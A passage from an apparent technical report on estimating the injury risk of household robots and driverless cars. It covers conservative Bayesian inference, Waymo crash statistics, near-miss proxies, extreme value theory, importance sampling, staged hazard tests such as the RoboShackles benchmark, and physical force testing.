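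Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic. Under it, a rate between 10 and 11 injuries an hour is as plausible as one between 0 and 1. The Jeffreys prior, another common way to represent ignorance, changes the chance to the square root of T/(T + S), which raises the chance of doubling a clean record from 50% to 71%. When the data contain no events, the choice of prior makes a large difference, even between two priors meant to represent ignorance.

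### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is no higher than our design goal". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

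For a clean record, the worst prior is simple. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because any lower rate would explain a clean record better. The other 10% goes just above the limit that the company wants to meet, because a much higher rate would probably have produced an event already. The confidence that the rate is below the limit is then

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

where θ is the prior confidence in the goal, ε the goal, p the limit and n the clean exposure.

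Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's question of how far a car must drive without a death to show that it is as safe as a human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles for 95% confidence. If the developer is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough, but if the developer is only 10% sure, the car needs 476 million.

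The table applies the formula to the household robots, with a limit of one serious injury per million hours. By the rule of three, the robots need 3.0 million hours without a serious injury, which would take them 2.7 years.

| Prior confidence that the policy meets its goal | Goal of 1 per 2 million hours | Goal of 1 per 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3 million hours (9.4 years) | 5.2 million hours (4.7 years) |
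| 50% | 5.9 million hours (5.4 years) | 3.0 million hours (2.7 years) |
| 80% | 3.1 million hours (2.8 years) | 1.6 million hours (1.4 years) |
| 90% | 1.5 million hours (1.4 years) | 0.8 million hours (8 months) |

*Clean hours for 95% confidence. Years and months are for the whole fleet.*

If the company is 80% sure that its policy meets the goal of one serious injury per 2 million hours, which is half the limit, the method saves no time.

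With 90% prior confidence, a single death would also raise the car's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, far more than the 435 million that the ordinary calculation requires. This happens because the developer's belief allows for a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible. In the worst case, a death is therefore strong evidence that the car is less safe than the developer believed.

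### When the new version is probably no worse

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to updates. Suppose the old version of the car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the developer is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles, and if the developer is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the 90% belief in the design goal applied only to the old version, but it is still lower than RAND's 275 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to an unchanged vehicle as the seasons change.

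The formula can replace the arbitrary one-fifth discount in the robot example. Suppose the company is 90% sure that the old version causes at most one minor injury per 100,000 hours, a tenth of the insurer's limit. With 50,000 clean hours on the old version and 10,000 on the new, the company can be 96% confident that the new version meets the limit if it was 95% sure that the update did no harm, and 84% confident if it was only 80% sure.

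More clean hours on the old version can make the result worse. With 500,000 hours instead of 50,000, the 96% falls to 22%. In the worst case, the old version's rate is exactly one injury per 100,000 hours, so about five injuries would be expected in 500,000 hours. The clean record makes that rate unlikely, and the main remaining possibility is that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it much less safe.

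Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied a similar problem in nuclear power stations, where operators sometimes replace an emergency shutdown system with one they think is better. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected probability that the new system fails is 11%, mostly because the assessor hasn't ruled out that it always fails. Just ten successful tests reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. But with these beliefs, no number of tests can bring it below 0.1%, so testing can't show that the new system is better than the 1 in 1,000 claimed for the old one.

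To get below that floor, the assessor must state the probability that the old system was much better than 1 in 1,000. If the assessor gives a 50% chance that the old system had no faults, 10,000 successful tests of the new system lower the worst-case figure to about 0.004%. An engineer might defend that belief for a simple shutdown circuit, but it would be very hard to defend for a neural network that handles knives and hot pans.

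Littlewood and colleagues also found that assessors who are certain the new system is no worse than the old one can be too optimistic if they use their probabilities for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even though this seems cautious. In one example, this method gives an expected failure probability of about 9 per million after 100,000 successful tests, while the worst-case expected failure probability is 26 per million. The method gives too little weight to the possibility that the old system was terrible and the new one is better but still bad, with a failure rate just low enough to pass the tests.

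### How much of the conclusion comes from the prior

A sceptic could object that these methods mostly return the belief the developer put in. In the car example, 69 million clean miles raise the developer's confidence from 90% to 95%. A developer who was 95% sure at the start wouldn't have to drive at all. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary Bayesian methods. In their example, an observer sees 1,000 clean hours and wants to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer must have believed the chance was 46% before seeing any of those hours.

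Salako and colleagues reply that the conservative method at least makes the belief explicit. It adds no hidden assumptions, and it lets an assessor see how much extra confidence would come from a more convenient prior. They insist that assessors base their statements of belief on the evidence alone, and call choosing the statement that gives the most favourable result "an unethical and dangerous practice".

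This answers the objection about hidden optimism, but it doesn't show that the stated belief is true. The method considers only the worst case consistent with that belief, so if a developer says 90% when the evidence supports 50%, the result will be overconfident. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved to be as safe as intended, but household robots have almost no such history.

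An insurer can still use the method in reverse, to work out how confident a company must have been beforehand to justify its claim. Suppose the company completes one year without a serious injury and claims 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours. To justify that claim, the company must have been about 92% sure before the year began that its policy met the goal of one per 2 million. The insurer can then ask what evidence the company had at that time.

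## Counting milder events in place of serious injuries

Some of that evidence could come from events milder than a serious injury. In the running example, showing that the rate has halved takes 65 days for minor injuries but 18 years for serious ones. If the two rates always fell together, the company could use data on minor injuries to support its claim about serious ones.

Driverless cars are the best available test of that assumption, because one fleet has now driven far enough for researchers to measure injuries at several levels of severity.

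### Waymo's record

Waymo began as the Google project whose 1.3 million miles Kalra and Paddock examined in 2016. It now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers the 220.6 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of March 2026. The cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 94% fewer than the roughly 50 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo's latest figures run to the end of June.

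| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

*Counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.*

The human benchmark comes from police records in the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The Waymo and human figures both include crashes that someone else caused.

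Based on RAND's figures, results like these had looked decades away, because RAND's longest distances were for showing a 20% reduction in deaths, which human drivers cause about once in 92 million miles. On Waymo's streets, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death about once in 4.7 million miles. By the exact test described earlier, showing a 20% reduction in such crashes would take about 660 million miles, but showing a 90% reduction takes only about 22 million.

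The benchmark rate for injury crashes is also high, which shortens the test. It is 3.77 per million miles, compared with RAND's national figure of 0.77 reported injuries. Waymo's benchmark covers busy city streets, adds an estimate for injuries that drivers don't report, and counts each vehicle in a crash separately.

### Deaths

Waymo's mileage is still too low for a claim about deaths. Both 220.6 million and 271.3 million miles fall short of RAND's threshold of 275 million, which applies only if there are no deaths. At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet must have passed 275 million in early July 2026, but by then people had died in crashes involving its cars.

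In January 2025, a speeding car hit a Waymo that had stopped at a red light in San Francisco. One person died in the pile-up, according to a summary on the programming site SegmentFault. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reports that another car then ran over and killed the rider. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) mentions a fatal collision without identifying it. That collision may be one of these two, so there have been at least two deaths.

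With two deaths, the rule-of-three multiplier rises from 3.0 to 6.3 and the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. This is a rough estimate because RAND's national rate counts each death once, no matter how many vehicles were in the crash, while any fatal crash involving a Waymo vehicle counts fully against Waymo. The company also says it hasn't driven enough to test deaths separately.

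If Waymo counted both of these crashes among its three serious ones, two of the three were fatal. Three crashes are too few to estimate what share of serious crashes are fatal, but it would be rash to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

The estimated reduction in serious crashes is still changing. It was 92% in an earlier Waymo update, then 94% and 95%, while the reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%. A crash in Los Angeles in July 2026, after the period covered by the latest data, could raise Waymo's count of serious crashes from 3 to 4. A car hit a pedestrian, swerved across the road and struck a Waymo vehicle (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026).

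### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison using crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. It counted any crash that a driver would normally report to the police, which is a milder event than an injury.

Crashes involving human drivers and robotaxis are hard to compare because they are reported under different rules. Drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. Until 2025, federal rules made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The 1,692 records covered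 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public roads with the automation running. They judged 22% of these crashes reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring, although IIHS had to get the mileage from Waymo.

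The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own data for San Francisco show a larger reduction in injury crashes, 90%. The periods and methods differ, but anyone relying on the 35% figure alone would have badly underestimated the reduction in injuries.

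IIHS criticizes the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies. Teoh and colleagues also warn that researchers won't be able to keep reading every crash description by hand as fleets grow.

### When the ratio between severities changes

Waymo's improvement over human drivers was larger for more severe crashes: 68% for crashes that a driver would report, 82% for injuries, and 95% for serious injuries and deaths. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, and Waymo has about 61. (The March figures gave about 17 and 52.) If Waymo's injury crashes had been serious as often as those of human drivers, about 10 of the 183 would have been serious. Only 3 were, and the chance of 3 or fewer at the human rate is less than 1%.

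Some of the gap may come from how people record crashes. Waymo corrects its human benchmark for unreported injuries, but not for unreported serious ones. Without the correction, the benchmark would have about 12 injury crashes per serious one, and the gap would be wider. Waymo also can't confirm that a crash was serious until it gets the police report, so its count of three may rise.

But the kinds of crash have changed. Collisions between vehicles at junctions make up 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's. Nearly half of Waymo's are front-to-rear collisions, compared with 17% for human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 recent Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Being hit from behind usually does less harm than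 being hit from the side at speed. Waymo's cars avoid most of the crashes that a careful driver could avoid, and the remaining crashes tend to be milder.

A forecast based on injury crashes would have been too pessimistic about Waymo. The same kind of forecast could be too optimistic about a robot if, for example, the new household policy moves more gently but also does more cooking.

| Injuries per million hours | Old policy, minor | Old policy, serious | New policy, minor | New policy, serious |
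|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumps and pinches | 90 | 0.2 | 35 | 0.1 |
| Burns and scalds | 10 | 0.8 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Total | 100 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.3 |

Minor injuries have halved, as the company claimed, but serious injuries have risen by about 30%. Bumps and burns are each no more likely to be serious than before, but burns now make up a larger share of injuries. The company should therefore report minor injuries by type. Even then, a one-year test would miss the increase in burns more often than not, because in this example the company would expect 11 minor burns a year under the old policy and only 16 under the new one.

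A count of milder events misses some hazards entirely. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, and Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police records don't list vehicles that nobody hit. A count of robot contacts would also miss harm that a robot causes without touching anything, as in the earlier example of the lamp cord and the pitcher.

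### What minor injuries can prove

The rate of serious injuries is the rate of minor injuries multiplied by the number of serious injuries per minor one. Under the old policy, that ratio is 1 in 100. Suppose the new policy causes 55 minor injuries and no serious ones in its first year. By the rule of three, its ratio could still be as high as 3 in 55, more than five times the old ratio. At 55 minor injuries a year, that would mean up to 3 serious injuries a year. The company would get the same bound from the hours without a serious injury alone, so counting the minor injuries has not lowered it.

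Counting minor injuries helps only if the company has other grounds for putting an upper limit on the ratio of serious to minor injuries. With 55 minor injuries in 1.095 million hours, the 95% upper bound on the minor injury rate is 63 per million hours. If the ratio has risen by no more than half, from 1 in 100 to 1.5 in 100, the corresponding bound on the serious injury rate is 0.94 per million hours. The company could then claim after one year, instead of 2.7 years, that the new policy causes fewer serious injuries than the old one. The claim would still hold if the ratio had risen by up to about 60%.

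The old ratio also has to be right. In three years the old policy would cause about three serious injuries, and a count of three is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8. A company with a short record would need outside evidence, such as hospital data on how often kitchen burns lead to admission.

### Near misses that a robot can record

A near miss is an event that came measurably close to harm. Near misses are more common than minor injuries, and a robot can record many of them automatically. Each kind of near miss needs to be tested separately for how well it predicts harm.

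Contact force is the most direct measure for bruises and crushed fingers, but it does not measure the risk of burns. To use it, the company would have to show how often a contact of a given force injures a given part of the body, for children and frail people as well as healthy adults.

The minimum distance between the robot and a person can indicate a risk of collision before any contact occurs. But a robot handing someone a cup has to come close, so distance is useful only when combined with speed and the purpose of the movement. To validate this measure, the company would check whether close approaches predict later contacts in the same kinds of task.

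Dropped objects are easy to count but vary widely in danger, from a harmless towel to a pan of hot soup that may put someone in hospital. The log therefore needs to include each object's weight and contents, the height of the drop and who was nearby.

Interventions, in which a person takes over or stops the robot, depend partly on the person. Operators who come to trust the new policy will step in less often even if it is no safer. The company could show recordings from both policies to operators who don't know which is which, and compare how often they would have intervened.

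A measure can predict harm and still be a poor substitute for it. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo. Likewise, near misses can substitute for injuries in a comparison of robot policies only if injuries change with near misses when the policy changes. Finding more injuries in homes with more near misses is not enough to show this.

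That is hard to check with one fleet. If the company releases a new version every month, each version would cause about nine minor injuries at the old rate, give or take three by chance, so even a dozen versions would reveal a relationship only if it were strong. The relationship may also stop holding once developers train policies to reduce the near-miss count, because training may remove the near misses that sensors detect easily and leave the rest.

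### Extrapolating from near misses to harm

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often events worse than most of those on record will occur. Engineers use it for floods, and traffic researchers have used it to estimate crash rates from how narrowly cars miss each other.

To apply it to contact forces, an analyst chooses a threshold u that only the hardest contacts exceed. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which they exceed a high threshold approximately follow a formula called the generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that a contact above u also exceeds some higher force z is

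(1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the typical size of the excess and ξ describes how quickly very hard contacts become rare. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−(z − u)/σ). If ξ is positive, very hard contacts are more common than that, and if it is negative there is a maximum force that no contact can exceed. Multiplying this probability by the rate of contacts above u gives the rate of contacts above z.

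Suppose that the robots press on someone's hand with more than 80 newtons once every 100 hours, and that σ is 12 newtons. In 33 days the fleet would record about 1,000 such contacts. If the best estimate of ξ is 0, its 95% margin of error is about 0.06.

| Average hours between contacts above | ξ = −0.06 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 newtons | 38,000 | 15,000 | 7,900 |
| 200 newtons | 430 million | 2.2 million | 250,000 |

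At 140 newtons, the ISO/TS 15066 limit for a trapped hand, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of five. The company can also check the middle one, which predicts about seven such contacts in the same 33 days. At 200 newtons the estimates differ by a factor of 1,700, and the fleet would take years to check them. (For distances, the analyst extrapolates towards zero, where a near miss becomes a collision.)

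The method assumes that the hardest contacts are rarer versions of the ordinary ones. If a camera fault occasionally sends the arm forward at full speed, the analyst can't predict those blows from gentle contacts, however many are recorded. A force limiter causes a similar problem, since logs from months when it worked don't show how hard the arm would press if it failed. The analyst must also keep only the highest reading from each incident, because ten peaks from one trapped hand aren't ten independent contacts.

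### A collection of warning signs

Other warning signs appear before any contact. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 events involving humanoid robots from 48 research papers, 15 industrial demonstration reports and 63 online videos. Falls onto a person were the most common type of accident, at 14% of events. Two people identified 241 precursors in the events, such as a slipping foot or a sudden twist of the torso. In about 73% of the accidents, at least two precursors overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Robots can already detect many of these signs with motion, force and vision sensors, so the study is a useful guide to what a company should log.

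But the study can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many hours of operation produced the 126 events. The proportions may also reflect what people choose to film and publish, since a falling humanoid makes a more striking video than a pinched finger.

The collection also starts from events that went wrong, so it can't show how often a precursor leads to harm. Wen gives a formula that puts the probability of an accident at 0.12 after a foot slips, 0.46 if the torso then twists and 0.81 if the body also tips sideways. Wen chose the parameters behind these figures to demonstrate the idea in a simulated fall, and claims no experimental validation. Even if every fall began with a slip, the chance that a slip leads to a fall could be only 1 in 10,000, if the robot recovered from the other 9,999. To measure that chance, a company would have to log every slip, including those the robot recovered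 from, and the hours it spent walking.

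## Testing staged hazards in laboratories and simulation

A company can stage a dangerous situation in a laboratory or a simulator instead of waiting for it to arise in someone's home. It can then run the policy in that situation hundreds of times and count how often the policy acts unsafely. To turn that count into a rate for homes, the company also has to know how often the situation arises there.

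### Separating the hazard from the response

The hazard encounter rate is how often a robot meets a situation in which an unsafe action is possible, per hour or per task. The conditional unsafe-action probability is the probability that the policy acts unsafely once it is in such a situation. Multiplying the two gives the rate of unsafe actions for one kind of hazard, and adding up the products gives the total:

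unsafe actions per task = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + e₃c₃ + …

where e is the encounter rate and c the conditional probability for each kind of hazard.

Suppose a child reaches under the robot's moving arm in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and the policy fails to stop in time in 5% of those cases. The policy would then act unsafely once per 200,000 tasks on average. Estimating the rate of a rare event to a standard error of 10% takes about 100 events, so measuring this rate directly would take about 20 million tasks. At six tasks an hour, the fleet in the running example would need three years, and the robots would endanger a child about 100 times.

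If the company stages the hazard with a dummy, it needs only

(1 − c) / (c × 0.1²) = 1,900 runs

for the same precision in c. At five minutes a run, one robot could complete them in about four working weeks. The encounter rate still has to come from homes, and observing 100 encounters takes about a million tasks. But the company doesn't need the new policy for this. It can use recordings of earlier policies, other robots, or people doing the same chores.

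Both estimates have a 10% error, so their product has an error of about 14%. To bring that down to 10%, the company would have to double both samples, to 3,800 runs and 2 million tasks. Those 2 million tasks are still only a tenth of the number that direct measurement requires.

The method also makes a record with no failures more informative. After 300 staged runs without a failure, the upper bound on c is 1%. If the encounter rate really is 1 in 10,000, this hazard causes less than one unsafe action per million tasks. Supporting the same claim without staging would take 3 million tasks without a failure.

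The company may not need the encounter rate to compare two policies on a single hazard. If both policies encounter the hazard equally often, halving c, the probability of an unsafe action per encounter, halves the rate of unsafe actions. About 710 runs of each policy are enough to distinguish a c of 5% from a c of 2.5%, with 95% confidence and 80% power.

With several hazards, the encounter rates matter again, as in this invented example:

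| Hazard | Encounters per million tasks | Old policy fails | New policy fails | Unsafe actions per million tasks, old policy | Unsafe actions per million tasks, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child reaches under the arm | 100 | 5% | 1% | 5 | 1 |
| Cord has caught on something breakable | 20 | 40% | 10% | 8 | 2 |
| Robot carries a hot pan past someone | 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10 | 25 |
| Total | | | | 23 | 28 |

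A laboratory that staged each hazard equally often would measure a drop in the average failure rate from 15% to 4%, but unsafe actions in homes would rise by about a fifth.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The sum leaves out any hazard that nobody listed, so it is too low by the amount those hazards would add. Injury records help to fill in the list. But Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the hospital reports behind their test across types of injury, so the proportions in the test don't show how often a robot would encounter each hazard.

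Fleet recordings can show how incomplete the list of staged hazards is. Suppose reviewers find 500 hazardous situations in the recordings, including 15 kinds that occurred only once. The Good–Turing method divides 15 by 500 to estimate that about 3% of future hazardous situations will be of kinds absent from the recordings. These could include the most dangerous kinds.

The policy can also change the encounter rate. A robot that moves its arm in wide, slow arcs gives children more time to reach under it, while one that waits until a child has left the kitchen may rarely encounter the hazard. Recordings of people may also give the wrong encounter rate, because a toddler may be more curious about a robot's arm than about a parent's.

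One solution is to start the staged test earlier, at an event the policy has less influence over, such as a child walking into the room. The test then includes whatever the policy does to avoid the hazard. But if a child walks in during 1 of 100 tasks and the overall risk is the same as before, the policy fails in only 0.05% of runs. The company would need about 200,000 runs instead of 1,900, which is practical only in simulation.

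Staged scenes can also differ from real ones. A dummy that always reaches from the left at the same speed tests only one kind of reach, while the 5% is an average over all the ways real children reach. In a simulator, the robot's sensors and movements may also differ from those of the real robot. Encounter rates vary between homes, so estimating them requires a sample of homes, just as estimating injury rates does.

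### Staging dangerous scenes more often

Most staged runs are uneventful too, so a tester may want to concentrate on the scenes most likely to go wrong. Importance sampling lets the tester do this without distorting the estimate. The tester chooses scenes with probabilities q instead of their real probabilities p, and gives each failure a weight of p/q. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

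Suppose 10% of real reaches are fast. The policy fails in 41% of the fast ones and 1% of the slow ones, which gives the same 5% overall. The tester makes half the staged reaches fast. Each failure on a fast reach then has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each failure on a slow reach has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. In 1,000 runs, the tester would expect 205 fast failures and 5 slow ones, so the estimate is

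(205 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8) / 1,000 = 5%

A standard error of 10% of the failure rate now takes about 880 runs instead of 1,900. But if the tester made 95% of the reaches fast, each slow failure would have a weight of 18, and the same precision would take about 6,600 runs. If the tester left out slow reaches, the estimate would be 4.1%, and the tester couldn't detect the mistake from the data.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) rules out this mistake by requiring the tester to give every scene in which a failure is possible some chance of selection. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also guards against very large weights by combining two ways of choosing scenes. For example, if a fifth of the runs come from the real mix, no weight can exceed 5.

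The best-known application is in driving. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained AI-controlled background drivers to create dangerous situations for the car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for driverless vehicles, the team removed the long stretches of driving data in which everyone behaved as expected and kept the moments that demanded action, such as another driver running a red light. The team then tested a real car among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks. The method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

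To calculate the weights, the researchers had to know how often human drivers make each manoeuvre. Large traffic recordings can provide this, but there is no comparable record of how children behave around kitchen robots.

### Importance sampling with robots

Feng's group has since applied importance sampling to robots. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to rank scenes by how likely a policy is to fail in them. They used the ranking to choose test scenes and to choose scenes for training a specialist policy, which takes over from the original when the risk looks high.

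In one test, a simulated four-legged robot walked over bumps and hollows. The original policy failed in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would have taken about 2,800 runs on average to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100. With about 120,000 weighted runs of each system, He and colleagues estimated that the specialist and the original policy together failed in about 1.5 of 10,000 runs.

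Another test used a real robot arm, which had to put a banana on a plate. Across 50 trials, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2–16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3–6.6%). The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 12.4 trials. The intervals also don't include uncertainty from choosing the point at which the specialist takes over.

These were failures to complete the task, so they don't measure harm. For the walking robot, the count included falls and hard collisions, but also getting stuck or running out of time. A developer could use the same method to count unsafe actions, given a written definition of them. If the same network guides training and chooses the test scenes, a hazard that it misjudges may be rare in both, so the developer should choose the test scenes with a different network.

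Many learned policies generate their movements partly at random, so the same scene can end safely in one run and badly in the next. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk from this kind of randomness by altering a model's internal parameters to make the unwanted behaviour common, then weighting the results to recover its rate in the original model. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, though not on robots.

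### Building up to a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting is useful when a failure develops gradually. If a robot arm hits a child in 1 of 100,000 reaches, ordinary simulation would need about 10 million runs to produce 100 hits.

With splitting, the tester chooses a series of decreasing distances between the arm and the child, so that about a tenth of the runs that reach one distance go on to reach the next. The simulator saves each run that reaches the first distance, makes copies of it, and continues the copies with fresh random variations. It does the same at each later distance. With five stages, the last of which is contact, the estimated probability of a hit is the product of the five fractions:

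0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

Under ideal conditions, 22,500 runs, with 4,500 at each of five stages, would give a standard error of about 10%. In practice the tester would need more, because copies of the same run resemble each other.

The method requires a simulator that can save and restart a scene exactly, so it can't be used in real kitchens. It also requires a measure of how close the scene is to failure. Distance works for a slow collision, but gives no warning if the camera freezes and the arm suddenly swings. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines a similar step-by-step approach with importance sampling, and estimates failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 in numerical examples.

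### Searching for failures

A developer can also use software to search for failures. The software starts with ordinary scenes, changes details such as the lighting or the position of a cup, keeps the scenes that bring the policy closer to failing, and changes those again. Tsai and colleagues name several tools of this kind, including VerifAI, which steers simulations towards violations of written rules, and FATE-VLA, which uses learned predictions of failure. They propose steering the search towards physical harm and states from which the robot can no longer recover safely.

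When software searches for a policy's failures, the number it finds depends on how well it searches, so 200 failures in 1,000 runs doesn't show that the policy fails 20% of the time. Suppose a search finds 200 failures in an old policy and 50 in a new one. The new policy would still be more dangerous in homes if the old policy's failures all need a strange combination of lighting and clutter, while the new policy's happen whenever someone hands it a wet plate.

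Tests with a fixed list of faults have the same limitation. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, gave a simulated arm problems such as a slipping grip, out-of-date images and targets beyond its reach. Under these physical faults, the arm completed 55% of its runs, whether a language model or a simple script was planning its movements. It never succeeded when the target was out of reach, and without those runs the completion rate would have been 73%. The overall rate therefore depends on how many runs Joy gave to each fault. With five runs at each level of a fault, even a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

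Failure search can still add hazards to the list and show which scenes to select more often in importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* first searches for the regions where failures occur, then samples from them with weights to bound the failure probability. Runs from the search shouldn't count towards an ordinary failure rate.

### RoboShackles

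Some hazards are too dangerous to stage with people, so researchers have started to generate images of them. In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an AI image editor to make the opening frames of real robot-arm recordings dangerous, for instance by replacing a mug with a knife and putting a human hand nearby. They then used a video generator to produce clips of the accidents that could follow.

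The test has 200 clips in each of six categories. Two categories involve direct harm, one to a person's hand and the other to a whole person. The other four are fire, electricity, water and falling objects. In these four, the instruction may sound harmless, such as turning on a tap when the sink is already full.

Yin and colleagues gave 13 robot policies the opening frame and an instruction, and recorded the movements they produced. No robot carried them out. Each movement was a series of numbers. A policy passed only if the first six stayed below 0.01 in size at every time step, and any larger movement counted as unsafe.

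Ten of the 13 policies failed on every clip. Moto failed on 99.92%, World Guidance (WoG) on 98.92% and OpenVLA on 95.67%. The policies almost never responded to a dangerous scene by staying still, but this doesn't mean they would have hurt someone in nearly every case, because moving the knife away from the hand also counts as unsafe. The threshold also isn't comparable across policies, because they control different kinds of robot and produce between 7 and 26 numbers per step.

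The researchers then retrained WoG on 6,000 ordinary recordings and 6,000 dangerous clips, for which the correct response was not to move. Its failures on the test clips fell from 1,187 (98.92%) to 116 (9.67%).

| Category | WoG before retraining | WoG after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| Whole person | 100% | 8.5% |
| Fire | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| Electricity | 100% | 8.5% |
| Water | 100% | 8.5% |
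| Falling objects | 99.5% | 18.0% |

*Share of test clips in which the policy moved.*

The 95% interval for the new average is 8.12–11.47%. The true average may be somewhat higher, because Yin and colleagues trained six versions with different settings and chose the one with the lowest failure rate on these same clips.

The test contains no harmless scenes, so a policy that never moved would get a perfect score. The retrained WoG still moves, but its success rate on one set of ordinary simulated tasks fell from 73.7% to about 64%. On another set, the main text reports a drop from 46.9% to 43.8%, while the supplement reports a rise to 49.0%.

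WoG may have learned partly to detect traces of image editing, because all the dangerous scenes in its training data were edited images and all the safe ones were original recordings. A test with harmless edits, such as replacing the mug with a bowl, would help to show whether it did.

In the calculation for homes, 9.67% could serve at most as a rough value of c. It gives the six categories equal weight, but hazards in homes won't be evenly divided among them. The average would be 16% if falling objects made up 80% of the hazards in a home and the other five categories 4% each, but 2.7% if hands made up the 80% instead. The company would still need to know encounter rates and how many of the movements would endanger someone. Standing still can also be the wrong response, for example when a pan is already boiling over. Yin and colleagues warn against treating test results as a guarantee of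 safety, and plan to collect examples of robots safely resolving a hazard.

### Physical tests with dummies and force gauges

Forces are especially hard to judge in simulation. In Joy's simulator, normal grasps produced forces of 2,000 to 2,600 newtons, so the software counted a collision as violent only above 3,000 newtons. By comparison, the ISO/TS 15066 limit for a trapped hand is 140 newtons.

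A physical test can measure the force directly. The tester fixes a force gauge where the robot could trap a hand, with a spring and a layer of rubber to imitate how the body compresses. The robot's arm then drives into the gauge at its highest permitted speed and with its heaviest load. A pressure-sensitive film can show whether a sharp edge concentrates the force on a small area.

Passing the test shows that this arm, with this gripper, load and speed limit, stays below the force limit at the points tested. If a separate controller enforces the limits whatever the policy commands, the result remains valid after the company retrains the policy. But the test doesn't measure how often the robot will hit someone, and the result doesn't apply when the gripper is holding a knife.

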